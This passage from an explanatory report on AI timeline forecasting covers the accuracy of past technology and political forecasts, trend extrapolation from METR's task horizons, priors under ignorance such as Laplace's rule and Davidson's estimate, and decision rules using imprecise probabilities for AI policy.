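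Muehlhauser also complained that researchers had rarely designed their studies to show why one method did better than another, and that he could not tell how closely the old exercises resembled the forecasts his employer needed.

Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of at least 400 old forecasts, but it had problems too. The researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The researchers marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. In the notes that Open Philanthropy published with his review, Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

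In *The Year 2000* (1967), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these forecasts. Richard Albright later had eight experts assess the list, and they judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Muehlhauser considered more charitable readings of the 90 to 95% statement. But the book also gives odds implying a chance of up to 83% for a separate list of "less likely" innovations, so Kahn and Wiener must have thought the main list likelier than that. Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident.

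In a 2002 paper, Albright reported that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computing and communication were accurate, compared with fewer than half in other fields. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, the spread of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts to homes. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives in mining. Engineers in computing and communication were already making components cheaper and faster every year, while Kahn and Wiener had no trend to extend for hibernation. All 100 forecasts were made 33 years ahead, so the time span can't explain why some were more accurate than others.

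AI forecasts have a poor record. For *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the recent predictions looked much like old ones that had already failed. If forecasters keep putting the date about twenty years away, whatever the year, they may be choosing one close enough to interest readers but too far off for anyone to check soon.

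Armstrong and Sotala's findings are a good reason to distrust dates given without an explanation. They are less informative about dates calculated from measurements, because most of the 95 predictors had no long series of measurements to extend. Also, not all of the predictions have failed. A 2012 prediction that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away meant it would arrive between 2027 and 2037.

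### Accuracy at one, five and twenty-five years

The best evidence on how far ahead people can forecast comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who wrote questions he could score later. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported on experts' forecasts about politics and economics since the 1980s. People often cite the book as proof that nobody can forecast more than five years ahead, and Tetlock encouraged that reading. He and Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that there was no evidence of anyone predicting geopolitical or economic events ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", apart from lucky hits.

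Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected. The figures in his notes, converted into everyday units, are roughly as follows.

| | Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts captured |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years ahead | 15 percentage points | 16% |
| Experts, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 16 percentage points | 13% |
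| Non-experts, 1–2 years ahead | 15 percentage points | 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 14 percentage points | 13% |

The experts in Tetlock's book became slightly less accurate the further ahead they forecast, but they predicted little of the variation in outcomes even a year or two ahead. The book also contains almost no evidence about forecasting ten years ahead, because only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock wrote it.

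Tetlock's later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, mostly used questions that closed within one to six months. Muehlhauser reproduced a chart from an unpublished report on the tournament, showing forecasters' accuracy at different times before a question closed. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at putting more than 50% on the right answer. The best performers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, did much better and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thought this was compatible with accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods.

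That inference is weak because some of the questions were about whether an event would happen by a certain date. These get easier as the date approaches because there is less time left for surprises, so a rising curve can appear even if the forecasters can't forecast any further ahead than before.

Direct evidence about longer-range forecasts became available when the deadlines for Tetlock's oldest questions passed. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Each forecaster gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups judged which of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become nuclear powers. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession, force or negotiation.

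Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 across the three distances and everyone else averaged 0.057. On borders, specialists had no advantage, averaging 0.097 compared with 0.092 for everyone else.

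Errors grew with each additional year ahead, by about 0.002 on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders. At those rates, a non-specialist's score would go from about 0.04 at 5 years to 0.08 at 25 on nuclear weapons, and from about 0.06 to 0.16 on borders. This is a real decline in accuracy, but even the 25-year scores are clearly better than 0.25.

However, 0.25 is an easy score to beat, because most countries never acquire nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues also compared the forecasters with a benchmark that gave every candidate the same probability, equal to the proportion that actually changed. Of the 42 cases in the two years combined, one changed within 5 years, four within 10 and five within 25, so the benchmark would have scored about 0.02, 0.09 and 0.10. The specialists beat it by wide margins at 10 and 25 years, although they didn't know the proportions in advance. The benchmark's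 error also rises over longer periods, even though it always uses the right proportion. So part of the forecasters' decline in accuracy comes from longer periods containing more events, and only the rest from their foresight getting worse.

Most of the forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years raised that figure too little for the longer periods. If the risk is steady, a 10% chance in five years becomes 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, in 25 years. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance by 2031 and a 15% chance by 2051 implies, perhaps without meaning to, that the risk falls sharply after 2031.

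*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, credits it with assessing predictions systematically instead of picking one conspicuous success or failure. But Tetlock and colleagues warned readers not to conclude much from it. Only four of the 1988 forecasters were specialists, people spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of answers were zero, partly because the scale had steps of ten percentage points. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a chance of being right, and the period turned out to be calm. If a nuclear war had broken out, the specialists would have scored worse than everyone else, because they had thought it less likely.

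Websites where the public makes forecasts cover a wider range of subjects, and their scores can seem better for more distant events. In 47,548 forecasts by hobbyists on one such site, PredictionBook, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.162 for events less than a year away and 0.140 for events more than five years away. This is probably because people ask easier questions about the distant future. On any single question, forecasts made earlier were less accurate. On both PredictionBook and Metaculus, events happened less often than forecasters expected, and this bias seemed larger for more distant events. If AI forecasts share this bias, their dates are too early. But only 1,369 of the PredictionBook forecasts were for events more than five years away, so this is weak evidence.

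### How errors grow when people extend a trend

People who forecast AI from measurements usually extend a trend, and economists have studied how quickly such forecasts become inaccurate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer. They picked a past date, fitted a trend to the years just before it, forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecast with the actual cost. They repeated this 6,391 times.

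In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. They use logarithms because technologies tend to improve by a percentage each year. The shocks are permanent, so after a lucky year the technology continues from its new, lower cost. The same mathematics applies to rising measures of performance. In this model, a forecaster can be wrong for two reasons.

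- The shocks accumulate. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shock, the shocks of t years together have a variance of K²t.
- The forecaster has to estimate the trend from only m years of data. This estimate has a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake in every future year, which adds K²t²/m after t years.

The total variance of the forecast is therefore about K²(t + t²/m). The table shows the result for K = 0.5 and m = 10. About two-thirds of the time, the true value should be within the factor in the last column, above or below the forecast.

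| Distance | Standard deviation of the logarithm | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 years | 1.4 | 4 |
| 10 years | 2.2 | 9 |
| 20 years | 3.9 | 48 |

Farmer and Lafond found that actual errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, up to 20 years ahead. But the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs, so they added a correction. Doubling the squared error in the table raises the standard deviation at ten years from 2.2 to about 3.2, and the factor from 9 to about 24. Beyond 11 years, technologies also seemed to improve a little more slowly than the trend had implied.

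K varied widely, from 0.02 for American milk to 0.15 for solar panels, 0.24 for transistors and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. Technologies that improved faster usually had larger shocks. AI's task horizon has grown faster than any of the 53 technologies improved, so its K could well be above 0.5.

Farmer and Lafond's results probably somewhat overstate how predictable technological progress is. They dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because these showed no clear improvement over the whole period, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster today can't know whether a promising technology will turn out to be one that Farmer and Lafond would have dropped.

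### Levels and dates in METR's trend

The AI trend that people most often extend is METR's task horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but every 196 days since 2019. If a model has a horizon of 16 hours today, the horizon would reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours, in about 1.7 years if the faster rate continues and 3.7 years if the slower one does.

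| | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon after 1 year | 275 hours | 58 hours |
| Horizon after 10 years | 18 billion working years | 3,200 working years |
| Time until the horizon reaches 2,000 hours | 1.7 years | 3.7 years |

The two forecasts of the horizon differ by a factor of about 5 after one year and more than 5 million after ten. Neither ten-year forecast means much, since nobody has ever set a task that would take one person 3,000 years. But the forecast dates for a horizon of one working year are only two years apart.

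The forecasts of the horizon separate quickly because the ratio between the faster and slower trends grows by a factor of 4.7 every year. But the time needed to reach any given horizon differs only by a constant factor of 2.2, because both trends need the same number of doublings and each doubling takes 2.2 times as long at the slower rate. Going from 16 to 2,000 hours, for example, takes about seven doublings. So a person can know almost nothing about how capable AI will be in 2036 and still have a fair idea of when it will pass a particular level in the next few years.

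A large uncertainty about how far a technology will advance becomes a small uncertainty about dates only when the technology changes quickly. Solar panel prices fell by about 0.10 a year on the logarithmic scale, with K = 0.15. Using Farmer and Lafond's 33 years of data, the simple formula gives a standard deviation of 0.54 at ten years. That puts the future price within a factor of about 1.7, but it equals more than five years of normal progress, so the date at which panels will reach a given price is hard to predict. METR's longer trend rises by about 1.3 a year. With seven years of data and K = 0.5, the standard deviation at ten years is about 2.5, which leaves the horizon uncertain by a factor of 12 but equals only about two years of progress.

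An error of two years is far smaller than Ord's 80% interval, which spans 97 years. The calculation is so precise because it assumes that the trend continues, that METR measures it correctly, and that we know which horizon amounts to transformative AI. Most of the uncertainty in Ord's distribution comes from doubts about assumptions like these.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. When it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it could report only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, so the starting point of the example is uncertain. That month METR also corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If the starting value is 20% too high, the 2,000-hour horizon arrives only one to two months later. But lower values for recent models also mean that recent growth was slower than one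 doubling every 89 days.

The faster trend covers only about two years, which is too short to apply Farmer and Lafond's full formula to yearly changes. The formula multiplies the squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes in the data, because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same few years. It works only if m is greater than three. METR measures several models a year, so a statistician could use shorter steps, but the data would still come from one brief and unusual period.

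Nobody knows what horizon transformative AI would need, or whether any horizon would be enough. METR's tasks have clear goals and software can usually check the answers, whereas a scientist often has to decide what is worth doing and may wait years to learn whether it worked. If transformative AI needs a horizon of 200,000 hours instead of 2,000, the dates in the example become 3.3 and 7.3 years away. If it needs something that the horizon doesn't measure, such as skill with laboratory equipment, METR's trend might continue for a decade without letting us predict the date.

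### What could break the trend after about 2030

AI models have improved partly because companies have trained them with rapidly growing amounts of computing power, money and data. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), the research institute Epoch AI concluded that by 2030 a company could probably do a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. It found that the tightest limits were electricity supply and advanced chip manufacturing.

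Money may run short soon afterwards. Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. If costs grew at that rate for another ten years, one training run would cost about $6 trillion, roughly a fifth of current annual US GDP. Investors might pay that if AI had already made the world much richer, but otherwise the growth in spending has to slow.

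Data is also a limit. Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that companies would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Companies can also train models on model-generated text and on problems whose answers a computer can check. Both work well in mathematics and programming, but it is less clear how much they help in subjects where answers can't be checked quickly.

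Better methods could make up for slower growth in the inputs, since researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. But growing computing power helps them find those methods by letting them run more experiments. If growth in the inputs slows in the 2030s, progress in methods may slow too.

These limits are a reason to put more probability on transformative AI arriving in the next several years than in the several after that, as Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term does. If it hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, the fast growth that made it seem close will probably be ending. But progress could also speed up just as the old inputs run short, if AI takes over enough AI research to start the intelligence explosion that Chan and colleagues describe.

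Farmer and Lafond's formula allows for ordinary deviations from a steady trend, and the errors they measured reflect some past changes of trend. But the formula can't account for evidence that a particular trend is approaching a limit or might become self-reinforcing. After about 2030, a forecaster of AI has to judge how likely each of these is, with little help from the measurements from 2019 to 2026.

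### How far the dates on Metaculus have moved

Forecasts can shift by decades when people have to guess both the trend and the threshold, as they have on Metaculus. The average wait for AGI there fell from about 50 years to about 5, which moved the expected date from around 2070 to around 2030. By late July 2026, the forecast for the "first general AI system" had moved about two years later, to October 2032.

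The forecast also depends on how general AI is defined. To count as the first general AI system, an AI has to pass a two-hour conversation test against human judges who are trying to expose it, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, among other things. A separate Metaculus question about "weakly general AI" has easier tests that involve no physical work, and in July 2026 its forecast date was August 2028. The choice of definition therefore changes the forecast by about four years. Neither question is about when AI will double the rate of scientific progress.

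A shift of four decades doesn't show that the old forecasts were foolish. Someone who gave a median of 2070 may also have thought 2032 quite possible, and AGI may yet take until 2070. But a forecaster who reasons consistently shouldn't be able to predict which way their own forecast will move, because if they expect to name an earlier date next year, they should name it now. Since the dates moved so far in one direction, either forecasters were slow to adjust or several years of evidence surprised them in the same way.

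This history is evidence of how uncertain a single median date is, but it doesn't justify concluding that the date will keep getting earlier. By 2026, an official who had planned around 2070 would have seen the median move almost forty years earlier, and one who plans around 2032 should expect it to move again, in either direction.

### Is ten years a real boundary?

How far ahead people can usefully forecast depends on what they are forecasting and how much data they have, and the evidence doesn't show accuracy suddenly disappearing at ten years. Forecasts of national borders still contained information after 25 years because borders change so slowly. Extrapolating METR's two trends just three years ahead gives task horizons that differ by a factor of about 100.

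In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the error from the estimated trend equals the error from accumulated shocks when the forecast distance, t, equals the length of the data used to fit the trend, m. Beyond that point, the trend error is larger. A trend fitted to ten years of data reaches this point ten years out. METR's full series covers about seven years, so it reaches this point in about 2033, and the faster trend since 2024 reaches it in about 2028.

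Measured trends are probably useful for forecasting dates over the next four or five years, but probably become much less useful soon after that, because the inputs may run short at about the time the forecasts extend beyond what the data can support. Later probabilities depend more on judgement than on measurement, and forecasters who use the same data will often disagree. They may have good reasons to reject a 1% or 99% chance of transformative AI before 2035, but they have no good way to settle whether the chance is 20% or 30%, and the decision in the export controls example depends on that difference.

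## How probable the near years are when the date is unknown

An official who cannot tell whether the chance of transformative AI before 2035 is 20% or 30% might set the forecasts aside and ask how likely someone with no special knowledge of AI should think it is in the next ten years. Some people say the chance is close to zero, because an event with no known date seems unlikely to happen soon. Others say 50%, because it either happens or it doesn't. Both answers rely on an old rule for assigning probabilities when relevant knowledge is lacking.

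### The principle of indifference

According to the principle of indifference, a person with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give them equal probabilities. Leibniz stated it in a 1678 memorandum. It works well for a die because the six faces are similar and there is no serious alternative way to count the outcomes.

The principle of indifference is much less reliable for quantities such as lengths or dates. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *Indifference*, describes a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If every length is equally likely, the probability that a cube has an edge of at most 1 cm is 1/2. But the same cubes have faces of up to 4 cm², and those with edges of at most 1 cm have faces of at most 1 cm², so spreading the probability evenly over areas gives 1/4. Spreading it evenly over volumes, which go up to 8 cm³, gives 1/8. The three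 descriptions are equivalent, and someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer one.

The same thing happens with AI. Suppose Clara knows only that transformative AI is between 1 and 100 years away. If she treats every year as equally likely, the chance of it arriving within ten years is 9/99, or about 9%. She could instead consider the speed of progress, measured as the share of the work remaining today that researchers finish each year, which is between 1% and 100%. AI arrives within ten years if the speed is at least 10%. If she treats every speed as equally likely, the chance of that is 90/99, or about 91%.

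### Even spreads over years and over logarithms

Spreading the probability evenly over the next 100 years gives the next ten years a 10% chance. This figure depends entirely on the length of the period. It falls to 1% if the period is 1,000 years and rises to 50% if it is 20 years. Choosing 100 years also assumes that AI will certainly arrive by 2126, which is a strong assumption when the date is unknown.

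A person who doesn't know whether the wait is closer to 3 years or 30 might spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of the wait, so that every tenfold increase gets the same share. If the wait is between 1 and 100 years, the ranges from 1 to 10 and from 10 to 100 each get half the probability, so the chance of arrival within ten years is 50%. An advantage of this spread is that Clara would get the same answer whether she thought about waits or speeds.

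The chance of AI within ten years also depends on where the range begins and ends. If the longest possible wait is 1,000 years, the chance falls to 33%. If the shortest is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, it rises to 67%. If people restart the spread every year, they also leave out past failure. Someone who had used it in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field, would have given AI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and could have repeated that forecast every year since. If we instead measure the wait from 1956, keep 2126 as the latest date and account for the 70 years without success, the chance for the next ten years is about 15%.

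### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is unknown but the same every day, and that before the first day every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The answer is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

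For AI, each year since 1956 counts as a failed attempt. After 70 failures, the chance of another failure is 71/72 next year, 72/73 the year after, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives a 71/81 chance of failure in all of the next ten years, so the chance of success within ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) gives two reasons for distrusting this method. Applied in 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, but ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. Counting each month as an attempt, instead of each year, raises the chance for the first ten years from 91% to 99%.

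The choice of time unit hardly matters after 70 years of failure, since counting in months gives a 12.5% chance of success in the next ten years and counting in decades gives 11%. The starting date matters much more. Davidson considers starting in 2000, roughly when the computing power of a human brain became affordable, because earlier failures may be weak evidence of what researchers can do with modern computers. Laplace's rule then gives 27% for the next ten years, compared with 4% if we start in 1800.

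### Davidson's estimate and what has changed since

Davidson wanted a method that kept Laplace's way of learning from failure but started from a more sensible first guess. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and from then on heard only how much effort was going into AI research and that nobody had yet built AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

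His most important input is the chance of success in the first year. He estimated it from projects and inventions that resemble AGI in some way. For example, he listed 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had achieved, which had taken a median of 75 years. He chose a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300, and called all the arguments for these figures fairly weak. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 is like starting with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. After 64 real years of failure up to 2020, the chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or about 4%.

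Davidson also counted attempts by the growth in research effort or computing power instead of by years. When these grow quickly, each year contains more attempts, and his central estimates rise to 8% and 15%. He combined the three methods, allowed some probability that AGI is impossible, and got about 8% by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

One objection is that AGI may need a series of separate breakthroughs, which would make it too optimistic to give every year an equal chance of success. Davidson simulated a version that requires ten steps. It gave lower chances than the equal-chance version in the early decades, but after about 50 years the two agreed within a factor of two. If we know only that AGI has not arrived, nine of the ten steps may already be complete.

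The 8% is now mainly of historical interest. Davidson calculated that it would fall to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025, and by his definition nobody had. But his central case assumed that companies would spend at most $1 billion on computing for a single AI system by 2036, and Cottier and colleagues later estimated that the largest training runs would cost more than that by 2027. In Davidson's method, faster growth in computing means more attempts to build AGI, which raises the probability.

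Davidson also deliberately left out how capable AI already was. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. METR has since measured a task horizon of at least 16 hours, so AI's capabilities are now a reason to raise those probabilities. His method cannot determine by how much, because it has no input for how close researchers are to AGI.

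### What ignorance does and doesn't establish

| Method | Chance of arrival within ten years |
|---|---|
| Even spread over the next 1,000 years | 1% |
| Even spread over the next 100 years | 10% |
| Laplace's rule, counting from 1956 | 12% |
| Laplace's rule, counting from 2000 | 27% |
| Even spread over the logarithm of the wait, 1 to 1,000 years | 33% |
| Even spread over the logarithm of the wait, 1 to 100 years | 50% |
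| Davidson's central estimate in 2021 | 8% for AGI by 2036 |

Not knowing when AGI will arrive is no reason to treat the chance of it arriving soon as negligible. To put the chance for the next decade as low as 1%, a person has to spread the probability over a thousand years or have some other reason to think the task extremely hard. Davidson found that seven decades of failure could not by themselves justify a chance much below 5% by 2036. Anyone who went lower must have believed before the research began that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, which may be right but is a claim to know something about AI.

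Ignorance does not determine the probability either. The ten-year figures in the table differ by a factor of 50, and choosing between them requires some knowledge of AI or of similar projects. Other methods would add to the choice. For example, a reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested spreading the probability over the people who ask about the date of AI instead of over years. If the number of people asking keeps doubling until AI arrives, about half of all who ever ask will do so during the last doubling period, so someone asking today should expect AI soon.

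Statements about dates count against Scott Alexander's claim on Astral Codex Ten that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. Giving 50% does no harm in his example, whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", because nobody knows how that statement relates to any other. But suppose Clara is totally uncertain whether transformative AI will arrive in the next five years, in the five years after that, or in the five after those. If she gives each statement 50%, her probabilities add up to 150%, although at most one of the statements can be true.

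She could apply the rule to only one statement, but then the answer depends on which one she picks. Alexander saw this fault in the argument that extinction is only one of a hundred scenarios. Dividing the future into "true" and "false" is the same method with two scenarios. He was right that someone who gives a probability much lower than 50% needs a specific argument for it, but someone who gives 50% needs one too.

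### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to AI risk probabilities

If not knowing the date does not provide a probability, perhaps governments should make policy without one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued this about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by citing similar past events, a reliable model or a good forecasting record, but none of these works for extinction from AI.

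Extinction from AI has no reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases from which to estimate its probability. Car insurers have drivers' records, and choosing a different set of them might change the estimated risk by 20%. Forecasters have tried comparing extinction from AI with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

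Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids without having observed a catastrophic impact, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can calculate how frequency falls as size rises. They can also calculate how large an asteroid must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has an equivalent model for AI. Some researchers estimate the computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions tenuous, and the comparison doesn't measure the risk of losing control of AI.

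That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously from person to person. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other. A quarter of the experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower than that. Few participants changed their minds, and their written reasons were mostly speculation about how a superintelligence might behave.

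A good record on other questions cannot show which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, but such events almost never happen, so the exaggeration barely affects her score. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

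Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring methods also impose an unlimited penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the top of her range. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they added that a cost-benefit calculation must also include the effects of restricting AI, which are equally uncertain. Nobody can measure the benefits people lose when a government restricts AI, or be sure that a restriction reduces the risk instead of increasing it.

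This is a strong argument against treating a figure such as 3% for extinction like an insurer's estimate, but a weaker one against probabilities for dates. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can usefully forecast AI milestones, because milestones are frequent enough to show who is good at it. Their complaint is that the milestones are often too easy. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity as performance in graduate exams. Their two imaginary forecasters also differ only on risks below 1%. People who disagree about the next ten years are more often choosing between 10% and 50%, and a dozen or so comparable events would usually show which forecaster was closer.

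### Can a government avoid using a number?

An official who refuses to state a probability still has to decide what to do. Suppose an emergency plan costs $1 billion, saves $40 billion if transformative AI arrives within ten years, and is otherwise useless. If she wants the lowest expected cost, she acts as if the chance of arrival were at least 2.5% when she funds the plan, and at most 2.5% when she rejects it.

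Her choice does not show that she has an exact probability in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being undecided. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one raises its offer by a dollar, but someone who is undecided, perhaps because one job is in a city she has never seen, may still be undecided after the raise. An official can be undecided about AI in the same way, even though the budget forces her to choose.

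Aryeh Englander, a reader of the 2024 essay, replied that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" the risk of extinction. He asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. He thought governments should check that their policies help whether the risk is high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that the state justify its restrictions is about the proper use of power, and it can be right even if the risk is large.

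Stating a probability also has practical advantages. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, points out that probabilities let the public track who has predicted AI progress accurately, and that they can supplement scenario planning. For example, a minister who has read five scenarios for 2030 could ask which ones forecasters consider likely.

### Choosing with a range of probabilities

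People who find a single probability too precise can represent their beliefs with a set of probabilities, like a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that nobody can put a number on every probability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. Later writers developed the use of sets, which is called imprecise probability.

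For example, if an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions, the chance of drawing red is 1/3, but the chance of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But many of them would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests the opposite. No single probability for blue can explain both choices, but a range from 0 to 2/3 can, if people also dislike unknown odds.

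You need a decision rule to choose between options when you have a range of probabilities. A common one is maximality, explained briefly in *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question on an effective altruism forum. With this rule, you prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the range. You may choose any option that no other option beats in this way.

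Suppose a government thinks the chance of transformative AI within ten years is between 5% and 50%. If it arrives and nobody has prepared, the damage is $200 billion. The emergency plan costs $1 billion and reduces the damage to $160 billion. A strict licensing system costs $20 billion, mostly in lost benefits, and reduces the damage to $80 billion. These figures are invented. The table gives the expected total cost of each option in billions of dollars.

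| | 5% chance | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Emergency plan | 9 | 33 | 81 |
| Licensing | 24 | 36 | 60 |

Maximality rules out doing nothing because the plan is cheaper at every probability in the range. The government reaches this conclusion without settling whether the chance is 5% or 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly prefer policies that suit many estimates of the risk.

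### Where the rule fails to decide

Maximality permits the government to choose either the plan or licensing, because the plan is cheaper if the chance is below about 24% and licensing is cheaper above that. With a wider range, the rule may exclude even fewer options. If one committee member thinks the chance is only 1%, doing nothing costs $2 billion and the plan costs $2.6 billion, so the plan is no longer cheaper than doing nothing across the whole range, and all three options are permissible. The rule is least useful to the people who are most uncertain, and they also have to decide where their range ends, which their ignorance gives them no basis for deciding.

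A government could break the tie with Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that restrictions need a stronger justification, and choose the plan. Or it could use a different rule, such as Γ-maximin, one of several that Troffaes (2007) compares with maximality in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. Under Γ-maximin, a person chooses the option whose worst expected result is least bad. In the example, the worst results all occur at 50%, where licensing costs $60 billion and the plan $81 billion, so a government using Γ-maximin would choose licensing.

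Γ-maximin considers only the most pessimistic member of the committee, who may be pessimistic about the policy rather than the date. Suppose one member suspects, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that licensing would make matters worse, and expects it to raise the damage to $220 billion. At a 50% chance of arrival, licensing would then have an expected cost of $130 billion, and Γ-maximin would select the emergency plan. Bradley favours imprecise probabilities, but his conclusions about applying such rules to climate decisions were largely negative.

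## How much weight the short timelines of leading researchers deserve

An official who puts the chance of transformative AI between 5% and 50% may try to narrow the range by asking the people who build it. A prominent group, including heads of AI companies, expects it soon, and advocates of urgency cite this as the view of leading researchers. But the median date in the two largest recent surveys is in the 2040s or later.

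### What the surveys found

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers who have published at leading conferences, asking when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The latest results were published in September 2026, but the answers were collected in December 2024. The median date was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. The median in 2016 was 2061.

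AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people, of whom about one in ten replied, and analysed 1,580 responses. It thinks the leading AI companies are under-represented, because they now publish less at the conferences it drew on. The answers also predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which covers the previous round, suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI were less likely to open the survey. AI Impacts found that most groups had responded at similar rates in that round, but it couldn't know the opinions of people who never replied.

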